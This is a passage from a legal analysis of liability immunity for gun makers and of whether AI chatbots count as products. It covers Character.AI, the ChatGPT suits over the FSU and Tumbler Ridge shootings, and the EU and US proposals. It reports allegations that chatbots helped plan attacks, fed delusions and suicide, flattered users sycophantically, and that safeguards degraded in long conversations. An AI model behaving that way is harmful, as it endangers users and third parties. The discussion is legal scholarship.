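Mexico also complained that the makers had not monitored dealers or stopped them from selling guns in bulk or from their homes. The Court accepted that a responsible maker might do these things. But federal law allowed both kinds of sale, and the makers did not become accomplices by failing to police independent shops.

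Mexico's remaining complaints were about the design and marketing of military-style rifles and of pistols with names such as "El Jefe", including one with a picture of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata. The Court answered that many ordinary Americans buy those rifles, and that law-abiding Hispanic Americans might like the pistols too. Other plaintiffs would find this standard hard to meet, because most products that appeal to criminals have some lawful buyers.

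The Court did not decide whether the makers' conduct was a proximate cause of Mexico's losses. The Federalist Society's *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, a commentary that defends PLCAA, welcomed the ruling as a "much-needed rebuke" to gun-control activists but acknowledged that it left many possibilities open. The reasoning could also help companies that don't sell guns, because the test comes from general criminal law. The law firm Weil's *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico's Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable* (2025) says the test requires a merchant to knowingly take steps to promote the crime.

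Justice Clarence Thomas, one of two justices who wrote separately, suggested that a plaintiff may need an earlier finding, in a separate case, that the company broke the law, because otherwise the company might have to defend itself against a criminal accusation without the protections of a criminal trial. If courts adopted his view, victims could seldom use the predicate exception unless a prosecutor or regulator had already won a case, and the Sandy Hook families would probably have lost their suit.

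Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the main flaw in Mexico's suit was its failure to tie its claims to particular statutory violations. In her view, Congress preserved liability only for breaches of duties "that the People, rather than the courts, had chosen to impose". Her reading can still help victims, because state legislatures can impose new duties.

### New duties under state law

New York had already done so in 2021. Its law requires gun companies to use "reasonable controls and procedures" to keep their guns from being used illegally. The state, local governments and individuals can all sue, and plaintiffs have used the law against makers of untraceable guns assembled from kits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justices Won’t Hear Gun Industry Challenge to NY Liability Law* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court rejects gunmakers' challenge to New York liability law* lists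 nine other states with laws to hold the industry accountable, including California, Illinois and New Jersey, and reports that Virginia joined them in 2026.

A state law can count as a predicate only if it requires companies to behave in a certain way. In 2008 the highest court of the District of Columbia held that a local law making manufacturers of assault weapons strictly liable did not qualify. The Congressional Research Service explains that the law imposed liability without requiring the makers to operate in any particular way, so they had no duty to violate.

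New York's law could change the result in a case like Mexico's. The Supreme Court said that failures to act rarely make a company an accomplice unless it has an independent duty to act, and New York's law creates such a duty. A gun maker that knowingly has no reasonable controls may be breaking that law itself, so a victim would not need to show that the maker wanted any dealer's illegal sale to succeed. The victim would still have to prove proximate cause, which is difficult if the gun was stolen or resold several times.

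The trade association NSSF and several manufacturers challenged the New York law before anyone had enforced it against them, arguing that it conflicted with PLCAA (Insurance Journal, *Supreme Court Nixes Challenge to New York Law Allowing Suits Against Gun*, 2026). Their argument is reasonable, because a jury deciding whether a maker's controls were "reasonable" would be applying something very close to ordinary negligence, and the Supreme Court said in the Mexico case that Congress had not meant the exception to swallow the rule. New York can answer that PLCAA expressly lets plaintiffs rely on state statutes and does not limit them to narrow ones.

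The Second Circuit upheld New York's law in July 2025, partly because the companies had no evidence of an "undue burden" on the gun trade, according to Armstrong & Getty's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge To New York Firearms Liability Law* (2026). The US Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in June 2026. That does not endorse the ruling, though Boies Schiller Flexner's *The Supreme Court's Cert Denial in NSSF v. James Paves the Way* (2026) takes it as a sign that states still have room to legislate. Because the companies had challenged the law as a whole, a company could still argue that PLCAA protects it from a particular suit under the same law.

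### Arguments for and against immunity

The statute's supporters said it was unfair to make a lawful, heavily regulated industry pay for other people's crimes. Senator Larry Craig, its sponsor, called the suits abusive and said they did nothing to reduce gun violence. Senator Dianne Feinstein replied that the law normally holds a negligent company liable even if someone else is liable too. Her objection is strong, because the statute also protects a company whose carelessness contributed to a shooting, unless the victim can use an exception.

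Supporters also warned that litigation could ruin gun makers, and that a single successful suit might destroy the industry. Opponents answered that only 57 of 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved the industry. But the number of suits is a poor measure of their cost. Chicago alone sought $433 million, and the companies had to pay lawyers even when they won. Congress could still have reduced the risk while barring fewer claims. An earlier version of the bill would have let victims sue over recklessness or gross negligence, but the final version dropped that exception.

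The best argument for PLCAA is that elected legislatures should decide how to regulate guns. A jury in one state can impose costs on a company that sells throughout the country, and the people who bear those costs can't vote the jury out. Critics can reply that state legislatures were already free to overrule their own courts, as Maryland's did after *Kelley*, and that Congress took the choice away from states that preferred to let judges develop the law. The state laws passed since 2021 weaken this criticism, provided they survive further challenges, because they allow a legislature that wants more liability to create it.

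The most direct objection to the statute is that victims may get nothing. J.R. Gustafson's parents could not sue the maker or the shop, and the 14-year-old who shot him is unlikely to have money. Congress considered but did not adopt an amendment to exempt suits over injuries to children. A supporter of PLCAA could reply that victims can still sue the shooter, a careless gun owner or a shop that sold to an obviously dangerous buyer, but these rights are worth little if the shooter has no money and the shop did nothing wrong.

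Critics also say that immunity weakens the incentive to make guns safer. Suppose a maker could prevent ten deaths by adding a better loaded-chamber indicator to a million pistols, at $5 each, and would have to pay $1 million for each death it was liable for. If it were liable for all ten, spending $5 million on the indicators would save it $10 million. If it were immune for seven of them because the shooter committed a crime by pulling the trigger, the indicators would save it only $3 million, so leaving them out would be $2 million cheaper. Liability would then no longer give the maker enough reason to add the indicator, though a legislature could require it and some buyers would pay extra for it.

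Finally, an early dismissal can keep evidence from coming out. Plaintiffs usually get a company's internal records through discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. Mexico lost before that stage, partly because it couldn't show what the makers knew about particular dealers. The industry can fairly answer that every plaintiff must begin with a plausible claim, and that discovery is expensive enough to push innocent companies into settling. But PLCAA makes the problem worse by requiring a knowing violation, since the best evidence of what a company knew is often in its own files. Members of Congress have introduced bills to repeal all or part of PLCAA in every Congress since 2013, and some would also let plaintiffs use federal gun-tracing data in court.

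There is very little evidence about the statute's effects. The Congressional Research Service cites one study, published in 2024, which found that PLCAA increased handgun production and sales but had little effect on rifles and shotguns. Sales figures don't show whether more people were shot or whether makers left out safety features. It is also hard to separate the law's effect on sales from the many other causes of changes in sales, because the law took effect nationwide on one day.

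The evidence about the newer state laws is no better. The industry said New York's law would put it out of business. Everytown Law's *United States Supreme Court Denies Cert in NSSF v. James*, a statement from a group that litigates for gun control, says there is no sign of this after five years. That counts against the most extreme prediction, but it doesn't show whether the law has kept any guns from criminals.

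## Whether an AI system is a product

Guns, pressure cookers and batteries are obviously products, but AI models might not be, and OpenAI argued in 2026 that ChatGPT isn't one. Courts have to address this early because a product liability claim requires a product. If an AI model isn't one, an injured person could sue only for negligence or under some other statute, such as a consumer-protection law.

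Suppose a shop's website has a chatbot that gives a customer dangerous advice about cleaning products, and the fumes injure her. If the chatbot is a product, she can sue both the shop and the developer without showing that either was careless. If it isn't, she has to show that each company she sues was careless.

### Products, services and information

The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Electricity and some other things also count if they are distributed and used in much the same way. Services, such as a carpenter's work, don't count.

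*AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) describes how courts treated software as a service for decades and generally settled disputes over it under contract law, using the agreement that users must accept before they start. A chatbot resembles a service in some ways. Customers pay for continuing access, the developer runs the model on its own computers, and each answer is tailored to the person asking.

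An AI system resembles a professional service less when something goes wrong. A lawyer who gives bad advice usually harms one client, but a fault in a model can recur in millions of conversations, like a fault in a mass-produced lid. Paying by the month shouldn't matter much to whether the system is a product. The highest courts of California and Florida have extended strict liability to companies that lease goods, because the reasons for holding manufacturers liable apply to lessors too.

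The remaining category is information, or speech. As in the mushroom encyclopedia case, courts have refused to apply product liability to the ideas in *Dungeons & Dragons* books and in video games that allegedly inspired killings. The physical book or disc may still be a product. Authors would publish much less if they had to guarantee that every idea was safe.

An AI system's lack of physical form is a poor reason not to treat it as a product. Some courts treat aeronautical charts as products, even though a pilot who crashes because of a bad chart is harmed by the information on it rather than by the paper. The parties in AI cases therefore argue mostly about whether the plaintiff is complaining about the system's design or the content of its messages.

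### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after allegedly becoming obsessed with chatbots on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its founders and Google.

The company asked the court to dismiss the product claims, arguing in part that the chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025. She held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

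Some of Garcia's complaints were about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also complained about the app's design, saying that it didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and presented its characters with human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects. She relied partly on an earlier Florida case, in which a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. The app counted as a product in that case because he was complaining about how it worked and not about any idea it expressed.

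The distinction is easy to apply to an age check, which is separate from what the chatbot says. It is much harder to apply to human mannerisms, because a chatbot displays them through its words. Retraining a chatbot to sound less human changes nearly everything it writes, whereas a publisher can change a book's binding without changing the text.

Conway also let the claims against Google continue, under the rule for component makers that featured in the battery cases. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting. Conway had to take the allegations as true at this stage, and she let that claim continue because Google, unlike Twitter in *Taamneh*, had allegedly catered to the app maker's specific needs.

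The company argued that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive the chatbots' words. Conway let the company assert that right on their behalf, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to video-game characters and social media, which receive protection, but had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. She cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in a 2024 case whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to an AI tool.

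The case settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Conway had refused to let the defendants appeal early. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it was the first major one on the subject, and other judges can follow its reasoning.

### Other rulings

Henson (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* that courts used to dismiss claims over harmful algorithms at an early stage and resisted calling algorithms products. She sees the recent cases as a turning point. The results are still mixed, and many of the cases concern software other than AI. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 decision in which a Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's app was a product.

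In 2023, two California courts disagreed about whether social media platforms could be treated as products. A state judge held that they were not products but let the plaintiffs sue for negligence. A federal judge, in a separate group of cases, considered the alleged defects one by one and thought some were similar enough to defects in physical goods to be treated as product defects. In March 2026, a jury in the state litigation found Instagram and YouTube negligent in how they designed and ran their platforms, so the plaintiffs won without a product liability claim.

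Meta, which owns Instagram, argued that the First Amendment barred the verdict. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* reports that the court rejected this defence because the liability was for the platform's design features, not the content on it. Meta may appeal.

Several courts have similar cases about chatbots but have not yet had to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In February 2026 a California Superior Court judge grouped suits against OpenAI in an order titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths among the eight suits in the original request, of people aged 16 to 48. The order decided only that the cases should be managed together, so McWaters and Stubblefield read too much into its title when they take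 it as further evidence that courts are willing to embrace the product argument.

In April 2026, a federal judge in California refused to pause another suit against OpenAI, over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The suit includes a strict-liability claim, but the dispute was over whether to wait for a related state case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In November, a North Carolina couple's product liability suit reached federal court in California. They allege that Google's Gemini, on a laptop issued by their 13-year-old daughter's school, coached her in planning suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

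Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Delaware judge let a defamation claim proceed over output from Google's Bard chatbot. The plaintiff, conservative activist Robby Starbuck, says Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault. His claim treats the chatbot's output as speech. Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation, so he doesn't need to show that Bard was a product.

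### The free-speech objection

Developers argue that plaintiffs say their claims are about design but are actually suing over words. Google made this argument in May 2026, when it asked a judge to dismiss a suit over the suicide of a man who had used Gemini. MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) reports Google's position that the complaint mentions the chatbot's design but the claims depend on its output, and that courts have consistently refused to apply product liability to such claims.

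The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* likewise argues that a chatbot's outputs aren't the kind of product that product liability law was meant to cover. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, criticised Conway for doubting that chatbots' replies are speech. That criticism has some force, because people read those replies for their meaning, and a government that could freely ban them could control much of what its citizens read.

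AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* accepts that the First Amendment doesn't bar defamation claims over a chatbot's false statements or protect outputs that amount to incitement or true threats. Outside such exceptions, a rule aimed at a chatbot's message has to survive strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest.

The strength of the free-speech objection therefore depends largely on the particular complaint. A claim that an app should have checked its users' ages is unlikely to face strict scrutiny, whereas a claim that a chatbot should never discuss suicide is plainly about its message. A claim that the chatbot should have shown a crisis line's number is harder to classify. The objection is weakest for AI agents, because they can do things other than express ideas, such as delete a hospital's records.

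Suing for negligence would not avoid the problem. The court in the mushroom case rejected the readers' negligence claim as well as their product liability claim, partly because of the First Amendment.

### American bills

Legislatures can decide whether an AI system is a product, within constitutional limits. Senators Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a Senate bill (S. 2937), would create a federal claim against AI developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and unreasonably dangerous products. Injured people, state attorneys general, and the US Attorney General could sue. Courts could infer a defect from the circumstances of an accident, much as they can under the malfunction doctrine.

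A deployer would count as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It could also be held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then try to recover the money from the developer. Foreign developers would have to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers before offering a system there. The last two rules would help someone like B.D., the boy who couldn't sue Samsung in Indiana, if an AI system injured them. A contract that unreasonably limited liability would be unenforceable, and states could pass stronger protections.

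The bill's definition of an AI system is broad. It covers software that uses "statistical or symbolic models" or other computational methods to help make predictions or decisions, which could include a route planner or a fairly simple spreadsheet.

The senators, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025, and Congress has not passed it. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. The idea still has support. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that on 30 September 2026 several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

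The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a narrower proposal. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published it in July 2026 as a template for state law, and it has no legal force unless a legislature adopts it. It covers only powerful general-purpose models that could cause death or other serious harm if they ran without meaningful human control. Such a model would be a product even if the developer delivered it as a service, and the developer would be its manufacturer.

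A developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else's substantial alteration of the model caused the harm. But routine retraining would not count as substantial, nor would any change that the developer should have known its release would make possible. Developers of open models would therefore lose much of the protection they might otherwise claim when a stranger removes the safeguards. This seems fair if removing them is easy and predictable, but it could also make developers reluctant to release models openly.

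The template keeps the usual kinds of defect and lists factors for deciding whether a model has one. Courts would consider whether people could realistically oversee and stop the model, how well the developer guarded against theft and misuse, and how thoroughly it tested the model before release. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and a court could assume that any missing records were unfavorable to the developer. Developers could not use contracts to make their customers pay for this liability, or defend themselves by saying that the model acted autonomously.

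The weakest provision treats any harmful output as part of the product. A state can define "product" however it likes in its liability law, but that definition can't remove First Amendment protection. The same problem could affect a New Jersey bill that, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, would treat chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable.

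### The European directive

The European Union has decided that software is a product. Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Its rules are therefore untested. It covers AI systems whether they run on the customer's device or over the internet. Like the American courts, it excludes pure information, such as the content of an e-book, so European judges may also have to separate a chatbot's design from its words.

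The injured person must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the directive makes each easier to prove. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

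Disclosure is a bigger change in Europe than it would be in the United States, where plaintiffs already have discovery. The presumption for complex cases could be very useful to plaintiffs suing AI developers, since even an expert may be unable to explain why a model gave a particular answer.

A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. If the product is still under its control, that knowledge includes what was discovered after the sale. Member states may remove this defence. A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arose after the sale, unless the cause was its own update or its failure to supply a necessary safety update. This exception could matter a great deal to developers that run and update their own models.

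The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses. The man whose agent agreed to a sponsorship in Davos could not use the directive to recover his money. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

### Gaps and distortions in product law

Even if courts and legislatures treat AI models as products, Ramakrishnan thinks product liability will miss some of the most serious harms. It applies only when somebody sells a product or otherwise distributes it commercially. He gives several examples in which a developer could cause harm without doing either:

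- An employee steals a badly guarded model and uses it to kill people.
- The developer gives a dangerous model to an outside tester without checking the tester properly, and a criminal on the tester's staff misuses it.
- The developer uses an unreleased model to promote its chatbots on online message boards, where it confirms a man's delusions about his brother, and he attacks the brother.

The victims in all of these cases could sue for negligence.

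A developer that openly releases a free model to gain a commercial advantage is arguably distributing it commercially, but one with no such motive almost certainly isn't. Courts could extend product liability to both kinds of developer. But everyone in the chain of distribution is normally liable, so a hobbyist who built the model into a free app might then have to pay for the model's defects too.

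Ramakrishnan also worries that product law would direct jurors' attention to the wrong things. Under California's instruction on design defects, jurors consider the cost and feasibility of a safer design. But engineers don't directly design a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because training finds them through automated trial and error. The victim's real complaint may be that the developer didn't test the model enough, or that an employee overlooked signs that a customer was planning a cyberattack. Victims can usually add a negligence claim, but courts may not treat it as separate from the design-defect claim. A California court held that a jury could not find General Motors negligent in designing a car while also finding that the design was not defective.

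Finally, he argues that product law pays too much attention to consumers. In 1998 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against a fertiliser maker after a bomber turned its product into a weapon. The victims couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A farmer's expectations were a strange standard to apply to people who had never bought fertiliser. The same problem could arise with AI. A safeguard that stops criminals from using a model to start a pandemic might also hinder legitimate biologists, so users might prefer the model without it even if everyone else wanted it kept.

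This last objection is much weaker in Europe, where a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person", not just a consumer, is entitled to expect. American courts could also use the risk-utility test, which can count harm to bystanders. But Ramakrishnan warns that judges sometimes let consumers' expectations influence that test too.

Sharkey, the best-known defender of product liability for AI, has a good answer to the objection about design, arguing that a plaintiff can use the developer's choices about training data, settings and testing as evidence in a product claim. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks the product framework can still distort the weight given to those choices. Sharkey also points to medical devices, which American law already governs through both regulation and product liability, even when they contain software that changes after sale. Lawsuits over such devices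 can reveal dangers that regulators missed.

Her answer works well for poor testing, because better testing would often have led to a different model or a later release. It works less well for the employee who overlooked the warning signs, since there may have been nothing wrong with the model. Under the Future of Life Institute's template, courts would consider monitoring when deciding whether a model is defective, but calling that employee's mistake negligence seems more natural. Ramakrishnan is open to strict product liability for some especially bad behaviour, such as encouraging a user's obviously psychotic delusions, as long as negligence remains available for everything else.

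## Crimes by users of AI and proposals to shield developers

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two men and wounded six other people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Police arrested Phoenix Ikner, a student who had used ChatGPT for over a year. He pleaded not guilty. Victims are now suing OpenAI, the chatbot's developer. PLCAA would have left them little chance of suing the makers of the Glock handgun and Remington shotgun that Ikner allegedly carried. No statute clearly gives OpenAI similar protection, although the White House has recommended one.

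### The Florida State University suits

Vandana Joshi's husband, Tiru Chabba, was visiting the campus for work when the gunman killed him. Joshi's *Complaint* (2026), filed in May, alleges that ChatGPT identified Ikner's guns from photographs and explained how to use them. It also alleges that ChatGPT discussed how many victims a school shooting needed to make national news and told him when the student union was busiest. According to the complaint, ChatGPT answered his questions on the day of the attack about what would happen after a shooting at FSU, including to the gunman.

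Most of these questions could be innocent if different people had asked them. A hunter might ask about a shotgun, and a visitor might ask when the student union gets crowded. But Ikner had also told ChatGPT that he was lonely and depressed, and had discussed earlier school shootings with it. Joshi's main complaint is that ChatGPT didn't connect these things or alert a human. *Alleged FSU shooter was 'co-conspiring' with ChatGPT, new lawsuit alleges* (Waagmeester, 2026) reports that Joshi is suing for negligence, gross negligence and defective design.

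Elizabeth Mall, a bystander injured in the shooting, sued in July. Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) emphasizes ChatGPT's design more, including its memory of earlier conversations, which was on by default, and its sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. She also lists safeguards that she says were feasible, such as detecting risks that build up over several conversations and suspending dangerous users. Madison Askins has filed a similar *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, and another survivor, Reese Gourley, sued in August, according to Sutton's *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (2026).

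Mall's evidence of sycophancy includes OpenAI's admission that one update had made a model too flattering. OpenAI released that update about a week after the shooting, so it can't have influenced Ikner. The episode does support her narrower point that OpenAI can adjust how flattering its models are.

Causation may be the plaintiffs' biggest problem. Mall alleges that Ikner could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. That is hard to believe, because he had guns and knew the campus. Both women say that shortly before the attack ChatGPT explained how to operate the shotgun, but they also say the shotgun failed to fire and Ikner used the handgun instead.

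ChatGPT's answer about when the student union was busy is more closely connected to the shooting. Ikner allegedly waited in a parking garage for nearly an hour and began shooting just before noon, within the busy period ChatGPT had given him. OpenAI could reply that a student would know without ChatGPT that the union is busy at lunchtime. The plaintiffs also argue that months of friendly conversation emboldened him. That theory doesn't depend on any single fact he learned, but a jury would have to decide what he would have done without the conversations.

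### OpenAI's defences

In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October it asked the court to dismiss three suits. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI argued that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product. The motions still appear to be pending.

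Gun makers also used the argument about a third party's crime before 2005. It is weaker if the defendant's conduct counts as careless because the crime was likely. Florida may also be a better state for these plaintiffs than New York was for gun victims, since Florida's highest court recognised a duty to keep anthrax away from killers. But anthrax is extremely dangerous and has few uses, and a judge may think that an AI's ordinary answers about guns and campus life are too different.

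An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's factual answers were available across the internet and did not encourage violence (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). The first claim is an argument about causation, because if Ikner could easily have found the same facts elsewhere, ChatGPT's answers may have made no difference.

The other argument is that the law protects people who publish facts, even dangerous ones. The readers poisoned by wild mushrooms lost their case partly for this reason. One widow has replied that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) gives her some support. In that case, a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but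 the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests that could "meaningfully enable violence", according to Claims Journal's *Family of Florida Mass Shooting Victim Suing OpenAI* (2026).

Whether OpenAI "could not have known" depends partly on what counts as knowledge. Its computers processed every message, but the plaintiffs don't allege that an employee read them before the shooting. OpenAI says it identified the account afterwards and gave the information to the police. Negligence also covers what a company should have known, so the court may have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have had a system to alert someone to these conversations.

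Mall quotes an OpenAI web page describing such a system. A small team reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others, and can ban them or refer an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI published the page in August 2025, four months after the shooting, so it doesn't prove that the system was working in April. The rule against using later safety improvements to prove a defect may also limit Mall's use of the page, but she could still use it to show that the system was feasible if OpenAI disputes that.

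The plaintiffs say that OpenAI should have alerted the police and that ChatGPT should not have answered. The defence that OpenAI had no duty to warn addresses only the first claim. American law is generally reluctant to make people liable for failing to stop someone else's crime, but it is more willing to do so when they carelessly helped. For example, a hardware shop may have no duty to report a customer who talks about hurting his neighbour, but it shouldn't help him choose a weapon.

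### Tumbler Ridge and other suits

OpenAI's claim that it could not have known is much harder to make about a shooting in Canada. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) that OpenAI had flagged and banned her account in June 2025 after she described gun violence, and that employees had discussed telling the police but decided not to. Victims and relatives accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting. The province is also suing, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

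OpenAI has asked a federal court in California to dismiss these suits too. It says it has no duty to warn like the one psychotherapists may have when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. That distinction is reasonable, since a therapist is a trained professional who knows the patient, but it is less convincing because OpenAI's employees had considered the risk. The company also says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times.

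Those numbers could help either side, because they suggest that the safeguards often worked but also that OpenAI's systems had detected something dangerous many times. The judge, Jacqueline Corley, has refused to keep the conversations secret, apart from limited redactions, but that ruling doesn't decide whether OpenAI is liable.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June on behalf of the public, names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe even though the chatbot had helped users plan killings. A consumer-protection claim like this has an advantage over the victims' claims because it is about what the company told customers. The Sandy Hook families also relied on consumer-protection law, but they still had to connect the advertising to the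 killer.

In September a federal judge sent Florida's suit back to state court in a ruling about jurisdiction (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later the attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a judge to temporarily halt OpenAI's development of new models until it adds more safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). That request goes well beyond what a victim would normally get from a damages suit.

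Uthmeier has also opened a criminal investigation. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* quotes his argument that if ChatGPT were a person, prosecutors would charge it with murder, because Florida law punishes anyone who "aids, abets or counsels" a crime. But a person who answered the same questions without realising their purpose would normally lack the intent to help commit a crime. A chatbot's intent is even harder to determine, and nobody has shown that OpenAI wanted the attack to succeed.

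The plaintiff in a North Carolina suit from November 2026 alleges more direct help from ChatGPT. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the plaintiff says the chatbot fuelled a woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him and get away with it. If that is true, OpenAI would struggle to argue that ChatGPT only gave her public facts.

### How far the gun analogy goes

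Gun makers often defeated negligence claims because several sales separated them from the crime. OpenAI supplies ChatGPT directly to the user and continues to do so throughout the conversation. It therefore resembles a gun maker that also runs the shop, which weakens its defense because gun shops have lost cases of the kind that makers won.

A gun maker usually doesn't know who owns its guns, but an AI developer may have records of a user's conversations. Waagmeester reports that the Florida Phoenix reviewed 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, from March 2024 until minutes before the shooting. ChatGPT could also use its memory of earlier conversations to tailor its answers, so OpenAI can't easily say that connecting those conversations was impossible.

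This difference favours liability, but a developer that has the messages may still be unable to pick out a killer. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 50 are planning an attack. A detection system catches 45 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, or about 50,000 people. About one in 1,100 flagged users is planning an attack. If human reviewers then clear 99% of the wrongly flagged users and none of the attackers, about one in 12 of those still flagged is planning an attack.

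Reporting the original 50,000 to the police would seriously violate their privacy and waste a lot of police time. Refusing to discuss guns with them for a while would do much less harm. A developer's knowledge is therefore a better reason to require the developer to refuse dangerous help than to require it to report people. The case for reporting is strongest after human review, as in Tumbler Ridge.

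A gun maker, like a battery maker, loses control of its product after the sale, but a developer that runs its own model can refuse a request or close a user's account. The New York judges wanted proof that gun makers had been in a realistic position to prevent a shooting. An AI developer is often in a realistic position to prevent a user's crime, which also favours liability.

The control is imperfect, though. OpenAI says Van Rootselaar was using ChatGPT months after it banned her, and that she then announced she would switch to other AI tools. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A court could treat this acknowledgment as an honest description of a technical limit or as evidence that OpenAI knew about the danger. Developers of open models lack this control, so the argument would apply to them mainly at the time of release.

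A developer's liability may depend on whether its model tailored its help to the user. Unlike a gun, which works the same way for everyone, a chatbot responds to what a particular user wants. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* and the Mexico case, the defendants benefited from having treated wrongdoers like their other customers. A developer can also argue that it offers everyone the same model on the same terms, but if the model writes someone a plan for a particular murder, the company has supplied something its other customers didn't get.

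Tailoring therefore strengthens the case for liability, and more specific help strengthens it further. The FSU suits are closer to the boundary of liability than the North Carolina suit, because a search engine might give much the same answer when a user asks when a building is busy. Negligence doesn't require intent, but without intent the plaintiffs would struggle to prove aiding and abetting, however detailed the answers were.

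ChatGPT has much broader lawful uses than a gun, which favours the developer. According to Joshi, it also helped Ikner with his homework and workouts. Plaintiffs argued that nobody should sell cheap handguns or the TEC-DC9, but it would be very hard to argue the same about a general-purpose chatbot.

A product's broad usefulness is a weaker argument against requiring a particular safeguard. A gun that works for a hunter will also fire for a criminal, but a chatbot can refuse to help plan an attack and still help with algebra. How much a safeguard burdens users depends on how many legitimate requests it blocks. If chatbots refused every question about guns, novelists, historians and hunters would all lose useful help.

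Another difference between guns and information helps OpenAI. The gun fired the bullets that killed Chabba, so it clearly contributed to the death, but a criminal could usually have found the same information elsewhere. Although an AI developer has a closer connection to the criminal than a gun maker does, its product may have contributed less directly to the injury.

### The White House proposal and other shields

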